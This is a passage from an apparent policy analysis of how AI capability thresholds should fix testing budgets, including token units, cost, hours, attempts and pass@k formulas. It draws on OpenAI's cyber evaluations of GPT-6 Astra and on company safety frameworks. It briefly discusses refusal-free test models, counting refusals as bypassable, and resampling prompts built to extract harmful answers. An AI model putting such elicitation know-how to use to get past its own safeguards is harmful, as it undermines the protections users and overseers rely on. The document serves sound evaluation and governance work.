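This threshold sets no limit on tokens, hours, money or attempts. A model would fit the wording whether it broke into a browser in ten minutes, needed a month, or succeeded once in 10,000 attempts. OpenAI does use numbers in another threshold. One of its definitions of Critical capability in AI research is a model that produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months.

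OpenAI's testing rules address the budget loosely. OpenAI intends its tests to approximate everything that the adversary in its threat model could get out of a model. Testers should therefore use the "highest-capability tier of system settings", a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, and the best scaffolds available. A developer following these rules cannot test only at low reasoning effort. However, the rules don't set a budget, so two testers could both choose the highest setting but stop their runs after one hour and 40 hours respectively. OpenAI also makes the final decision by "holistic judgment", so a score above or below the line it set in advance does not bind it.

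OpenAI commits to new testing when a significant change in how it deploys a model means the existing report no longer reasonably applies. Its examples are letting customers fine-tune the model, releasing its weights and adding significant new features. It doesn't list more inference-time compute, although that could count as a new feature. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, decides unclear cases.

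These rules may soon change. OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Much of the current text dates from 2023, before reasoning models made the test budget important.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Elicitation is one of the less common subjects in company policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 companies whose policies cover accountability and policy updates. Nine of them cover how often to test, and seven, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, cover elicitation.

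Anthropic has moved away from rules based on capability thresholds. In its first policy, it set capability levels with required safeguards for each and promised to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version that took effect in July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is organised around published risk reports, a roadmap for safety work and outside review. The first place to look for the budget behind an Anthropic finding is therefore the risk report on that model, followed by the policy.

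The May 2025 version had a more explicit standard. To clear a model, Anthropic had to show that researchers with enough resources to stand in for realistic attackers could not get sufficiently useful results from it. Anthropic would repeat the full assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training that also counts better methods, or after six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, similarly aimed to test again after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

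These numerical triggers depend on training and elapsed time. If a price cut let users run an unchanged model for ten times as long, it would not set off either company's compute trigger, and the six-month trigger would go off at that point only by coincidence.

Google DeepMind last updated its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) in April. The framework's main thresholds are "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a severe risk unless the company takes extra precautions. The April update added a second kind, "tracked capability levels", in some areas. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the update, calls it an improvement overall but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment, with little outside accountability. If so, Google itself settles any disagreement about whether its testers stopped too early.

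### How OpenAI decided that Astra was over the line

GPT-6 Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed at the Critical level, so it shows what budget the company uses when a threshold doesn't specify one. OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra and was pausing any work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model met the threshold. OpenAI released Astra two days later with additional safeguards.

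The evidence is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and the budget varies from one test to the next:

- ExploitBench consists of 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra had five attempts at each. If any attempt took full control of the program, the flaw counted as completely solved, and otherwise OpenAI combined the partial progress from all five. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested.
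- On ExploitGym, with 869 known flaws, OpenAI limited the tokens but not the time, and plotted the success rate against the tokens used. The text gives no figure for the limit.
- On SRE-Bench, which involves working out how 262 compiled programs function, OpenAI reported both pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and pass@4, the chance that at least one of four does. Astra's pass@4 was 99.2%, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.
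- In the expert-led tests, Astra attacked a real browser and the core of a real operating system. It ran at "Ultra" reasoning effort, with web access and up to 64 subagents, which are additional copies of the model that work on parts of the task.

The benchmarks alone could not have settled the question, because they mostly use flaws that are already public and the threshold concerns unknown ones. Astra had also seen some of the old flaws in training. In one ExploitBench task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different one it recalled from memory. A newer test set avoided this problem by using flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ends. While working on that set, Astra also discovered and used two unknown flaws.

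The expert-led tests match the threshold's wording much more closely. Astra broke into the operating system within 12 hours. It broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this version lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. With a 24-hour limit, Astra would have passed one of the two tests, and with a ten-hour limit, possibly neither. Hours also understate the work, since 64 subagents running for all 41 hours would total more than 2,600 agent-hours. Astra probably used fewer, but OpenAI does not report the tokens, the cost or the number of failed runs.

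A government that wanted to contest the finding could make several arguments. The threshold calls for "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI describes successful attacks on two in its own tests. The request to adapt the browser attack was arguably human intervention, although the experts were not allowed to give Astra any ideas. Irregular, which tested the model separately, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Its targets may have been harder, or its runs may have been shorter or used fewer subagents, but the system card does not give enough detail about Irregular's budgets to tell.

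I would not push these objections too far, and neither should an adjudicator. The threshold sets no budget, so a success at any budget counts, and OpenAI had good reason to be cautious with a model this capable. But OpenAI ran the tests and judged the results itself, and it ruled against its own product. Two states that distrust each other would not be able to agree on what "many" means.

It is also hard to tell how much of the step from High to Critical came from the model and how much from the test. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, and describes no 41-hour run with 64 subagents for that model. However, the automated tests suggest that the model made most of the difference. On 22 challenges modelled on OpenAI's internal systems, for example, Astra succeeded on ten and GPT-5.6 Sol on one.

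Budgets matter more where OpenAI concluded that Astra was below a threshold, because a small budget can produce that result by itself. OpenAI used five tests to assess AI self-improvement, where Astra fell short of the High level. In one, the model has to improve a smaller AI model using a single processor, and OpenAI cut the time limit from the original ten hours to five. In another, a set of machine-learning competitions, OpenAI used a high-compute setup to generate strong reference solutions, then ranked the model's ordinary solutions against them. The score measures how the model does without the extra compute, although OpenAI evidently has a way of supplying it. Both choices are difficult to reconcile with testing at the highest-capability settings, though neither proves that the conclusion is wrong.

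OpenAI already corrects for refusals that could make its biology test scores artificially low. It counts them as successes, since an attacker might find a way around them. On one set of questions, this raised Astra's score from 63% to 90%, above the experts' 80%. Token limits can also make scores artificially low, but the system card describes no similar correction for ExploitGym. Testers could report a second score that counts runs cut off by the limit as successes. If both scores fall on the same side of the threshold, the token limit did not affect whether the model crossed it.

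### GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think

Developers also sell versions of their models that spend more compute on each question by making several attempts at it in parallel. Two of these versions have led to disputes about whether a new budget requires new safety tests.

The first was the parallel-compute version of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025 without rerunning its safety evaluations. OpenAI considered the results for the ordinary reasoning version a strong proxy because the underlying model was the same.

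How good a proxy they were depends on whether each test's capability curve was still rising. OpenAI could have found out by rerunning a few of the tests and comparing the scores. The decision also seems hard to reconcile with the framework OpenAI had published four months earlier, which called for testing at the highest-capability settings. The omission probably mattered less in biology, because OpenAI was already applying its High safeguards to GPT-5. In cybersecurity, OpenAI had judged the model to be below High, and results from a larger budget might have cast doubt on that judgment.

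Google then released Gemini 3 Deep Think without its own model card, the document that reports a model's test results. Critics objected that a more capable system needed its own safety evidence. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, replied that outsiders could build such a system anyway. Anyone with access to the ordinary model can run it many times and combine the answers.

Brown's argument is a fair defence of the missing card. But if outsiders can get Deep Think's performance out of the ordinary Gemini 3, Google's tests for the ordinary model's card should have covered that level of performance before release. The argument is also limited because outsiders cannot copy any special training a developer has given the model for parallel work, and they may be worse at picking out the right answer.

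The EU Code partly addresses this, since more inference compute is a reason to update a model's report if it materially changes what the model can do. Google has signed the Code, but these reports go to the AI Office and need not be public, so the lack of a public model card does not show whether Google made the assessment. OpenAI was running up to 64 subagents in parallel by the time it tested Astra, so at least one developer now includes this kind of compute in some of its most important tests.

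### The texts compared

Anthropic's 2025 policy is no longer in force, but the table includes it because its elicitation standard and retest rule are useful models for a drafter.

| Text | Unit of budget | Attempts | Adversary assumed | When to test again |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| European Commission, Code of Practice | None fixed; "adequate" compute, with 20 business days as an example | None fixed; enough compute for parallel runs and repeats | Misuse actors in the developer's own risk scenarios | After a material change, including more inference compute; usually every six months for the most capable models |
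| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | None fixed; highest-capability settings | None fixed | The adversary in OpenAI's threat model | After a significant change in deployment or capability |
| OpenAI, cyber tests of GPT-6 Astra | Tokens in one benchmark; hours and subagents reported for the expert-led tests | Up to five in the benchmarks that give a number | Both well-resourced attackers and smaller operations | As in the Preparedness Framework |
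| Anthropic, 2025 policy | None fixed | None fixed | Realistic attackers | After a fourfold rise in effective training compute, or six months of better elicitation |

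## Choosing the unit and limit for a single attempt

Published tests do not use a standard unit that a drafter could copy. Of the 61 sources that McFadyen and colleagues surveyed, 19 gave a token limit, 14 a time limit, four a limit on turns, and four a limit on cost. The choice of unit matters because a run can be small in one unit and large in another, and developers can often change the ratio between them.

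### Tokens

Developers bill by the token, so their services record how many tokens each call uses, and a second party can add up the records. If a developer runs the test on its own machines, outsiders depend on its logs. In *The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi suggests using signed technical specifications and audit-grade logs to check a related figure, the largest reasoning budget a user can set for a single call. That figure would not work as the cap on a whole attempt, because one agent task can involve hundreds of calls.

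Each developer uses its own tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. If one tokenizer produces 20% more tokens than another from the same text, its model can process a sixth less text under the same token cap. Testers can correct for this by comparing how many tokens each tokenizer produces from a sample text.

Differences in computation per token are harder to correct for. GPT-6 Astra costs 100 times as much per token as GPT-6 Luna on one of the lists in *Flagship models*, OpenAI's price page, yet a cap of 50 million tokens treats the two alike. This matters little for a capability threshold, which depends on whether a particular system can do the task, but it makes tokens a poor measure of what an attacker would have to spend.

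A token count also leaves out the work done by programs the model starts. A model could write a password-guessing program in 1,000 tokens and leave it running on a rack of processors for a week. A token cap therefore needs a rule specifying the test computer and how long a command may run. In their tests with tools, McFadyen and colleagues stopped any command after 180 seconds.

### Money

A spending limit comes closest to what an attacker cares about, and an invoice is easy to check. But the same work can have several prices. OpenAI sells GPT-6.2 Astra at half the standard rate for jobs that can wait, and at two or three times the standard rate for faster service. On 1 March 2027, the highest rate rises from three to six times the standard rate. A developer testing its own model pays none of these prices.

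A spending limit would also let a developer make a model look safer by charging more for it. GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI offers to approved customers for security work, costs twice as much per token as GPT-6 Astra. Under the same dollar cap, GPT-6 Cyber would get half as many tokens.

Whether a new model looks more efficient can depend on whether its use is measured in tokens or money. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, reports in *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra used a third as many tokens per coding task as GPT-5.6 Sol but cost about 15% more. In the talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Noam Brown argued that testers should replace single scores with curves of performance against compute, and that safety frameworks should allow for realistic high-compute use. GPT-6 Astra would look much more efficient than its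 predecessor on a curve plotted against tokens, but most of that advantage would disappear if the curve were plotted against dollars.

### Arithmetic operations

Rules on training compute already count arithmetic operations, so counting them in tests too would let a regulator compare training and inference directly. A common approximation is two operations per token for every parameter (an internal number set by training) that the model uses. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters, processing 50 million tokens takes about 10^19 operations, a millionth of the EU's figure for training.

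Outsiders cannot do this calculation for most leading models. For example, OpenAI has not disclosed the size of GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. The approximation also fails for long agent runs. The model reads mostly the same text at every turn, and developers cache the results of earlier processing, so the real number of operations may be many times lower than the estimate. A developer can also switch to less precise arithmetic, so that each operation needs fewer resources but the count stays the same.

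### Turns and tool calls

In one turn, a model issues a command and receives the result. Turns are easy to count from a transcript, but some are much larger than others. When McFadyen and colleagues converted SWE-Bench Pro's turn limits into tokens, five times as many turns used 34 times as many tokens, probably because the model rereads a growing record at each turn.

Models also differ in how much they do per turn. On a set of office tasks, Artificial Analysis counted an average of 24 turns for GPT-6 Astra, 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. A limit of 50 turns would probably have cut off many of Fable's runs and few of Astra's. An agent can also get around a limit on turns or tool calls by putting 20 commands into one script or by handing work to subagents.

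### Hours

A time limit is easy to check, and people can take the same test under it. METR's RE-Bench (2024) used time budgets to compare AI agents with human experts on seven machine learning research tasks. With two hours each, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead. With 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents tried out ideas much faster than people but gained less from extra time. They would have met a threshold defined as "outperforms human experts" with a budget of two hours, but not with 32.

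The finding that agents gain little from extra time is now out of date. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a model that can work on loosely defined engineering problems for days. A 32-hour limit would have cut off at least half of GPT-6 Astra's successful runs on the Zero Energy range. The comparison with separate attempts in *When Agents Slow Down* suggests that long sessions still have limits.

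Hours are an unreliable measure of computation. Artificial Analysis lists GPT-6 Astra at 45 output tokens per second at its "max" reasoning effort, while other versions of its pages give 54 and 71. A 12-hour limit would allow 1.9 million output tokens at the lowest speed and 3.1 million at the highest. Anthropic sells a fast mode for Fable 5.2 that is up to 2.5 times as fast, at double the price. Subagents, such as those in OpenAI's browser test, distort the measure more because they add computation without adding hours.

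A drafter also has to say whose hours a text means, because a time horizon counts a skilled person's hours and not the agent's.

### Why "high" reasoning effort is not a quantity

A requirement to test at "high" or "maximum" reasoning effort should also give numbers, because developers decide how much thinking these labels refer to and can change it. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the five settings of Claude Fable 5.1 covered an elevenfold range in output tokens. At "max", the model used about 1.7 times as many output tokens as the earlier Fable 5 did at the same setting. OpenAI's "max" moved in the opposite direction between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, according to a coding comparison that ran both models at that setting.

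Settings with the same name also differ between developers. At "max", GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 got the same overall score from Artificial Analysis, but Astra wrote 27,000 tokens per task and Fable wrote 78,000.

"The highest available setting" is a better phrase, but the highest setting does not always give the best score. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* gives the model 50 points at "xhigh" and 49 at "max", although the one-point difference may be noise. It can also be unclear which settings are available. OpenAI ran its expert-led hacking tests of GPT-6 Astra at "Ultra", which is not among the five settings it lists for software developers using the model. A state that wanted a low score could argue that Ultra was not available, and its rival could point out that OpenAI had used it.

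A threshold text should therefore have testers try more than one setting, record each one, and count the best score they get within the numerical budget.

### Which tokens count

A limit of "50 million tokens" is ambiguous unless it specifies which tokens count. McFadyen and colleagues count everything the tested model reads and writes, including its reasoning, but they describe the usual limit on Humanity's Last Exam as 64,000 output tokens in one place and 64,000 total tokens in another. The distinction matters little when a model answers one short question, but an agent that rereads its record hundreds of times could use 50 times as many total tokens as output tokens.

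A drafter has to settle at least the following cases:

- Hidden reasoning. Developers often keep a model's full chain of thought from users. Those tokens should count as output, and the tester needs the developer's usage records to know how many there were.
- Cached input. Text that the model rereads from the cache should count towards the total, but testers should report it separately. In the agent tests that Artificial Analysis ran on Fable 5.1, most of the input came from the cache.
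- Subagents. The cap should cover the main agent and all its subagents together. Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand subagents, according to Anthropic, so a cap that applied to each one separately would be more than a thousand times as generous.
- Summaries. A summary does not end the attempt, and the tokens spent on writing it count. Otherwise, a tester could reset the meter each time the model's context filled up.
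- Judges. Software that only grades the result should not count, because an attacker doesn't need it. A model that picks the best answer or sends advice back to the agent should count, because an attacker would have to run one too.
- Substitute models. Anthropic's safeguards pass many requests about hacking and biology to less capable models. These wrote about 4% of the output when Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5.1 on general tasks, and the share could be much higher in a hacking test. The score would then partly belong to a different model. Testers should use a version without these safeguards and log which model wrote what.

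The rule on summaries must also set how long the record may grow before the scaffold shortens it. If each turn uses 64,000 tokens on average, a cap of 50 million tokens lasts for about 780 turns. If the scaffold lets the average rise to 500,000, the agent reaches the cap after 100 turns. Two laboratories could therefore both report a cap of 50 million tokens, although one allowed its agent almost eight times as many turns as the other.

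### Output-equivalent tokens

Most of this problem comes from giving tokens that the model rereads the same weight as tokens that it writes. *Thinking Costs Tokens* (Nolasque, Grey and colleagues, 2026) gives input tokens less weight by multiplying their number by the ratio of the input price to the output price. For GPT-5.4 mini, at $0.75 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, each input token counts as 0.17 output-equivalent tokens.

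They used this unit to compare two systems on 1,000 financial questions at 14 budgets. The simple system looked up evidence and answered in a single call. The elaborate one made a plan, drafted answers, checked them and, at larger budgets, repaired mistakes, all of which counted toward its budget. At 1,000 output-equivalent tokens, the simple system answered 180 questions correctly and the elaborate one only one, because planning had used up nearly all of its tokens. At 1,500, the elaborate system led by 24% to 20.6%, and at 42,000 by about 44% to 40%. If planning and checking had not counted toward the budget, the test would not have shown the elaborate system's weakness at small budgets.

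Nolasque and colleagues also show how to enforce a cap. Before each call, their software counts the tokens in the prompt, sets aside enough budget for the longest permitted answer, and refuses the call if too little is left. Afterwards it returns any unused budget. However, the paper's formula for the cap adds input and output without the weights that the text describes, and in a treaty that mismatch would be enough to cause a dispute.

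Long agent runs need a third weight for cached text, which is much cheaper than new input:

output-equivalent tokens = output + a × new input + b × cached input

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both cost $8 per million tokens of new input and $40 per million tokens of output, so *a* is 0.2 for both. Cached input costs $0.40 per million tokens at OpenAI and $0.20 at Anthropic, so *b* is 0.01 for Astra and 0.005 for Fable.

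Counting output-equivalent tokens has an advantage over counting money, because the count stays the same if a developer halves all its prices. But the count changes if the ratios between prices change. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1, it cut the price of cached input from $1 to $0.25 per million tokens and left the main prices unchanged, according to Artificial Analysis. A run with 48 million cached tokens, 1 million new input tokens and 1 million output tokens comes to 2.16 million output-equivalent tokens at the old ratios and 1.44 million at the new ones, although the model did the same work. A legal text should therefore state its own weights, such as 0.2 and 0.01, rather than refer to the developer's current price list.

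### One attempt in every unit

Suppose Laboratory B from the invented treaty dispute runs GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 up to its limit of 50 million tokens. The cost depends on the type of token, so the table shows two kinds of run.

The long agent run has the same mix as the last example, with 48 million cached tokens, 1 million new input tokens and 1 million output tokens. In the writing-heavy run, 70% of the tokens are cached, 20% are new input and 10% are output, the mix Artificial Analysis uses to calculate an average price. The costs use standard rates and leave out the extra charge for storing text in the cache. The times cover only writing the output and are based on the published "max" speeds of the previous versions, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis gives 69 tokens per second for Fable 5.1.

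| Unit | Long agent run, GPT-6.2 Astra | Long agent run, Fable 5.2 | Writing-heavy run, GPT-6.2 Astra | Writing-heavy run, Fable 5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total tokens | 50 million | 50 million | 50 million | 50 million |
| Output tokens | 1 million | 1 million | 5 million | 5 million |
| Output-equivalent tokens, at each developer's price ratios | 1.7 million | 1.4 million | 7.4 million | 7.2 million |
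| Cost | $67 | $58 | $294 | $287 |
| Writing time | 4 to 6 hours | 4 hours | 20 to 31 hours | 20 hours |
| Arithmetic operations | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Cost and time depend much more on the kind of run than on which of the two models is used. At a fixed total of 50 million tokens, the writing-heavy run costs four to five times as much as the long agent run and takes about five times as long. Under a limit of $100 or 12 hours, both long agent runs would finish, but both writing-heavy runs would stop well before the end. The long agent run is probably the better guide to hacking tests, since none of AISI's attempts at the 50-million-token limit cost more than $60.

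Some figures for a single run are just as unstable. Without the cache discount, the long agent run would cost $432 on either model. In OpenAI's fastest mode, it would cost about $200 today and $400 from March. If 64 subagents could divide the writing equally, the long run would need about five minutes of writing time, but an account's rate limits might prevent that. OpenAI limits customers on its lowest paid tier to 500,000 tokens per minute with GPT-6 Astra, so 50 million tokens would take them at least 100 minutes.

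The number of turns depends on the scaffold. At 64,000 tokens per turn, the long agent run has about 780 turns for either model. The published figures do not show how many turns each model would actually take, but the gap between 24 and 60 turns on the office tasks suggests that their counts could differ widely.

### Which unit for which purpose

Total tokens are the best available unit for the operative cap in a capability threshold. Both sides can check them in the logs, and AISI's measurements of how scores change with the budget use the same unit, so a drafter can base the limit on evidence. The text has to specify how long the record can grow before the scaffold summarises it, and it should require testers to report cached input, new input and output tokens separately. Anyone can then calculate the output-equivalent total, which is a fairer figure when two laboratories have used different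 scaffolds. That total could become the main unit once testers publish enough capability curves that use it.

The cost of a run matters when judging whether a real attacker could afford it. Testers should report the cost of each attempt with the date and the price list, but they should not stop a run because it reaches a certain price. Counting arithmetic operations is useful for comparing inference with training, or for an inspector with access to the developer's data centre. Recording the number of turns and the effort settings helps another laboratory repeat the test.

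A time limit makes sense as part of the task when speed is part of the danger, for example when an attack works only if it finishes before the defenders respond. In other tests, the time limit should be a backstop, set high enough that an agent normally runs out of tokens first. McFadyen and colleagues set a 90-minute timeout for each call to a model and reran any attempt that hit it. A treaty could adopt the same rule, so that failures caused by a slow server don't count as evidence that a model is safe.

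## Fixing the number of attempts and what counts as success

Even with a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt in the invented clause, Laboratories A and B could report different scores for the same model, because the clause doesn't specify how many attempts the model gets at each task or how many must succeed. Published tests are often just as vague. Of the 61 sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked, 34 don't give the number of attempts per task, and 28 don't give the number of answers a model may submit within an attempt.

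### Five scores from the same attempts

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of success on each attempt at any task in the suite, and the testers run five attempts per task. The table shows the expected score under five scoring rules.

| Measure | A task counts as solved if | Expected score | Whose situation this represents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| pass@1 | a single attempt succeeds | 30% | An attacker who gets one try |
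| pass@5 | at least one of five attempts succeeds | 83% | An attacker who needs one success and can recognise it |
| Best-of-5 | the attempt that a selection method picks is a success | 30% if the method picks at random, 83% if it is always right | An attacker with an imperfect way of checking |
| Majority vote | at least three of the five attempts give the right answer | 16% | Someone who cannot tell good output from bad but can compare answers |
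| All five | every attempt succeeds | 0.2% | Someone who needs the system to work every time |

Pass@k is a realistic measure for much of hacking, because an intruder knows when they have got in and can usually try again. If a failed attempt would alert the defenders, pass@1 is more realistic.

Majority voting requires answers that testers can compare, so it works for numbers but not for programs that break into the same computer in different ways. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two versions of majority voting. The first needs more than half of the attempts to be right, and the second takes the most common answer. Under the second rule, if the model's wrong answers are all different, the right answer can be the most common with two votes out of five, so the score would be well above 16%.

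*τ-bench* (2024), a test of agents on jobs such as customer service, introduced the "all k succeed" measure, written pass^k. It suits a company that wants to know whether it can leave an agent unattended. It is a poor basis for a ban on dangerous capabilities, because an attacker can discard the failed attempts and use one that succeeds. A state that wants to deploy a model might well propose it anyway.

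Some current models solve many more tasks at least once than they solve on every attempt. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage analytical work, gave several models three attempts per task. On one group of 48 tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded at least once on 54% and all three times on 31%. On another group, GPT-6 Astra scored the same on both measures.

The formulas behind the table assume that every attempt has the same chance of success. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that this holds only if earlier attempts leave the environment unchanged. In the invented suite, testers therefore have to restore the practice computer after each attempt. Otherwise a first attempt could make the second easier by leaving a stolen password behind, or harder by locking an account.

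The assumption also excludes learning from failure. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) say in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that their analysis doesn't cover methods such as code repair guided by error messages. A real attacker would keep notes between attempts and could do better than pass@k suggests. A real target, however, may change its passwords after the first break-in attempt, and a test that starts each attempt fresh captures neither effect.

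### Calculating pass@k from a limited number of attempts

If testers knew a model's true chance of success *p* on a task, pass@k would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. In practice they have only a count, say two successes in 20 attempts. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the formula that most researchers now use. With *n* attempts at a task, of which *c* succeed:

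pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. For *n* = 20, *c* = 2 and *k* = 5, there are 15,504 ways to choose five of the 20 attempts, and 8,568 of those selections contain neither success. The estimate is 1 − 8,568/15,504 = 0.447. The suite's score is the average of these estimates over all tasks.

Treating two successes in 20 attempts as a true rate of 10% gives 1 − 0.9^5, or 0.410. Chen and colleagues warn that this shortcut is biased, and the bias is downwards. Suppose the true rate is 10%, but one laboratory happens to see no successes in 20 attempts and another sees four. The shortcut gives them 0 and 0.67, which average 0.34, well below the 0.41 that a laboratory with two successes would report. Chen's formula is right on average over many repetitions of the test, although any single result can be too high or too low.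 A text that names pass@k should include the formula, because the two methods differ here by almost four points, which could decide a close case.

Kazdan and colleagues note that the formula works only if testers make at least *k* attempts per task. It's better to make several times as many, because estimates are unstable when *k* is close to the number of attempts, as *Don't Pass@k* (2025) warns. With five attempts and *k* = 5, one lucky success raises a task's score from 0 to 100%. With 20 attempts and the same *k*, it raises the score to 25%. Chen and colleagues made 200 attempts per problem to measure values of *k* up to 100.

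Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts at AISI's "Cooling Tower" range. Under Chen's formula, that gives a pass@3 (the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds) of 71%, while the chance that all three succeed is less than 1%. Ten attempts also leave the true success rate uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 65%. If a treaty banned systems that complete the range at least half the time, these attempts could not show whether the ban covered the model.

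Testers also need to choose the model's settings for the *k* they report. Chen and colleagues found that one of their models did best at a temperature of 0.2 when given a single attempt and at 0.8 when given 100. A higher temperature makes each attempt slightly worse but makes the attempts more varied, which raises the chance that one of them works. A laboratory that picks the best settings for pass@1 and then reports pass@100 will understate the model's ability. That model was tiny by current standards, but testers can easily check for the same effect in newer ones.

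### Who can tell which attempt worked

Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result of letting an oracle pick the best attempt. How much an attacker loses without the oracle depends on the task. The paper's best model, an early OpenAI system for writing short programs, solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt. With 100 attempts per problem and tests to identify a working program, it solved 77.5%. Without tests, the researchers chose the program to which the model had given the highest average probability, and the model solved 44.5%, so the 99 extra attempts produced only about a sixth of the gain they produced with tests.

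Checks that are usually right can also cap the results. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write at least 200 solutions to each programming problem in a set. They kept the solutions that passed a short set of tests, then ran these through a much longer set. Weaker models were more likely to write programs that passed the short set of tests but failed the longer one.

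Suppose a model succeeds in 2% of its attempts, and the attacker's check accepts every success but also 2% of the failures. In 1,000 attempts, the check will accept about 20 successes and 20 failures. An accepted attempt therefore works about half the time, and making a million attempts wouldn't raise that rate. Stroebl and colleagues conclude that some weak models can't match one attempt by a strong model, even with unlimited computation.

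They also measured what happens when accepting a wrong answer does harm. The best number of attempts was then often below ten, even though they treated computation as free. It was sometimes zero, because the likely harm from a false success outweighed the benefit of a real one.

These results come from 2024 models and human-written tests, and newer models probably write fewer programs that look right but are wrong. In a small pilot, McFadyen and colleagues found that, on some benchmarks, having a language model choose among a model's answers could recover much of the performance users lose when nobody tells them which answer is right. But the ceiling follows from arithmetic, so it applies to any model whose user has an unreliable way to check answers.

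For the invented hacking suite, pass@k is a fair measure because the hidden string proves that an attempt worked, and a real intruder would have similar proof. It's much less fair for instructions on making a pathogen, because a reader who isn't an expert may be unable to identify the one good set among 100 without trying them in a laboratory. A test of that risk should use pass@1, or best-of-n with a selection method that the assumed attacker would have. If the method takes human work, the cost per success should include it, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends for review effort.

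### Two models that both score 2%

Very different models can have the same average score. Suppose two models each average 2% pass@1 on a suite of 100 tasks. The first has a 2% chance of solving each task, while the second always solves the same two tasks and never solves the other 98.

With 100 attempts per task, the first model, which has a 2% chance of solving any task on each attempt, scores 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%. The second, which solves the same 2% of tasks every time, still scores 2%. Neither model would reach a 30% threshold measured by pass@1, and only the first would exceed it under pass@100. The first model is more useful to a patient attacker, who could use it against almost any of the targets. The second is more useful to an attacker who needs immediate success against one of the two kinds of target it can handle.

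Dragoi and colleagues propose a measure that keeps these cases apart. Cover@τ is the share of tasks on which a model's success rate is at least τ. For the first model, it is 100% at any τ up to 2% and zero above that. For the second, it is 2% at every level above zero. They also prove that pass@k is a weighted average of the same curve:

pass@k = ∫ *k*(1 − τ)^(*k* − 1) × Cover@τ dτ, with τ running from 0 to 1

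Pass@1 gives all success rates equal weight, but pass@100 puts more than 99% of its weight on success rates below 5%. So pass@100 is almost the same whether a model solves a task 10% or 90% of the time.

The choice of what counts as success can change which model looks best. Dragoi and colleagues trained the same model in five ways and tested each version on integration problems. The version trained with a method called GRPO had the highest pass@1, at 59.7%, but it solved only 48.7% of the problems at least 80% of the time. A version trained with another method, KL-Cov, solved 56.3% of them that reliably.

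A drafter can use the same idea by setting a minimum success rate for each task and counting the tasks that meet it. For example, a task could count if an attacker with ten attempts would have at least an even chance of solving it, which requires a success rate of at least 6.7% per attempt. The first model would score zero under this rule, although its pass@10 is 18%. McFadyen and colleagues' requirement of two successes in five attempts is a rougher version of the rule. A task that a model solves half the time has an 81% chance of meeting their requirement, and one that it solves 2% of the time has a 0.4% chance.

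Whichever rule a treaty adopts, testers should publish the number of attempts and successes for every task. Another laboratory can then calculate all of these measures, which it could not do from an average alone.

### How pass@k grows

On a single task, each new attempt multiplies the chance that every attempt fails by the same factor. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the chance that all of them fail drops to 35% after ten attempts and 1% after 44. Scores on whole task suites rise much more slowly at high *k*, and earlier researchers found that these scores often follow a power law.

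Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain how both patterns can hold. They examined repeated attempts at 128 mathematics problems and 159 prompts designed to get harmful answers from a model. For each problem or prompt, the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially as the number of attempts grew, as the simple formula predicts. But the easy tasks were soon solved, so the average then depended on a few tasks with extremely low success rates.

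*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives the result in a convenient form. For large *k*:

share of tasks still unsolved ≈ *A* × *k*^(−*b*)

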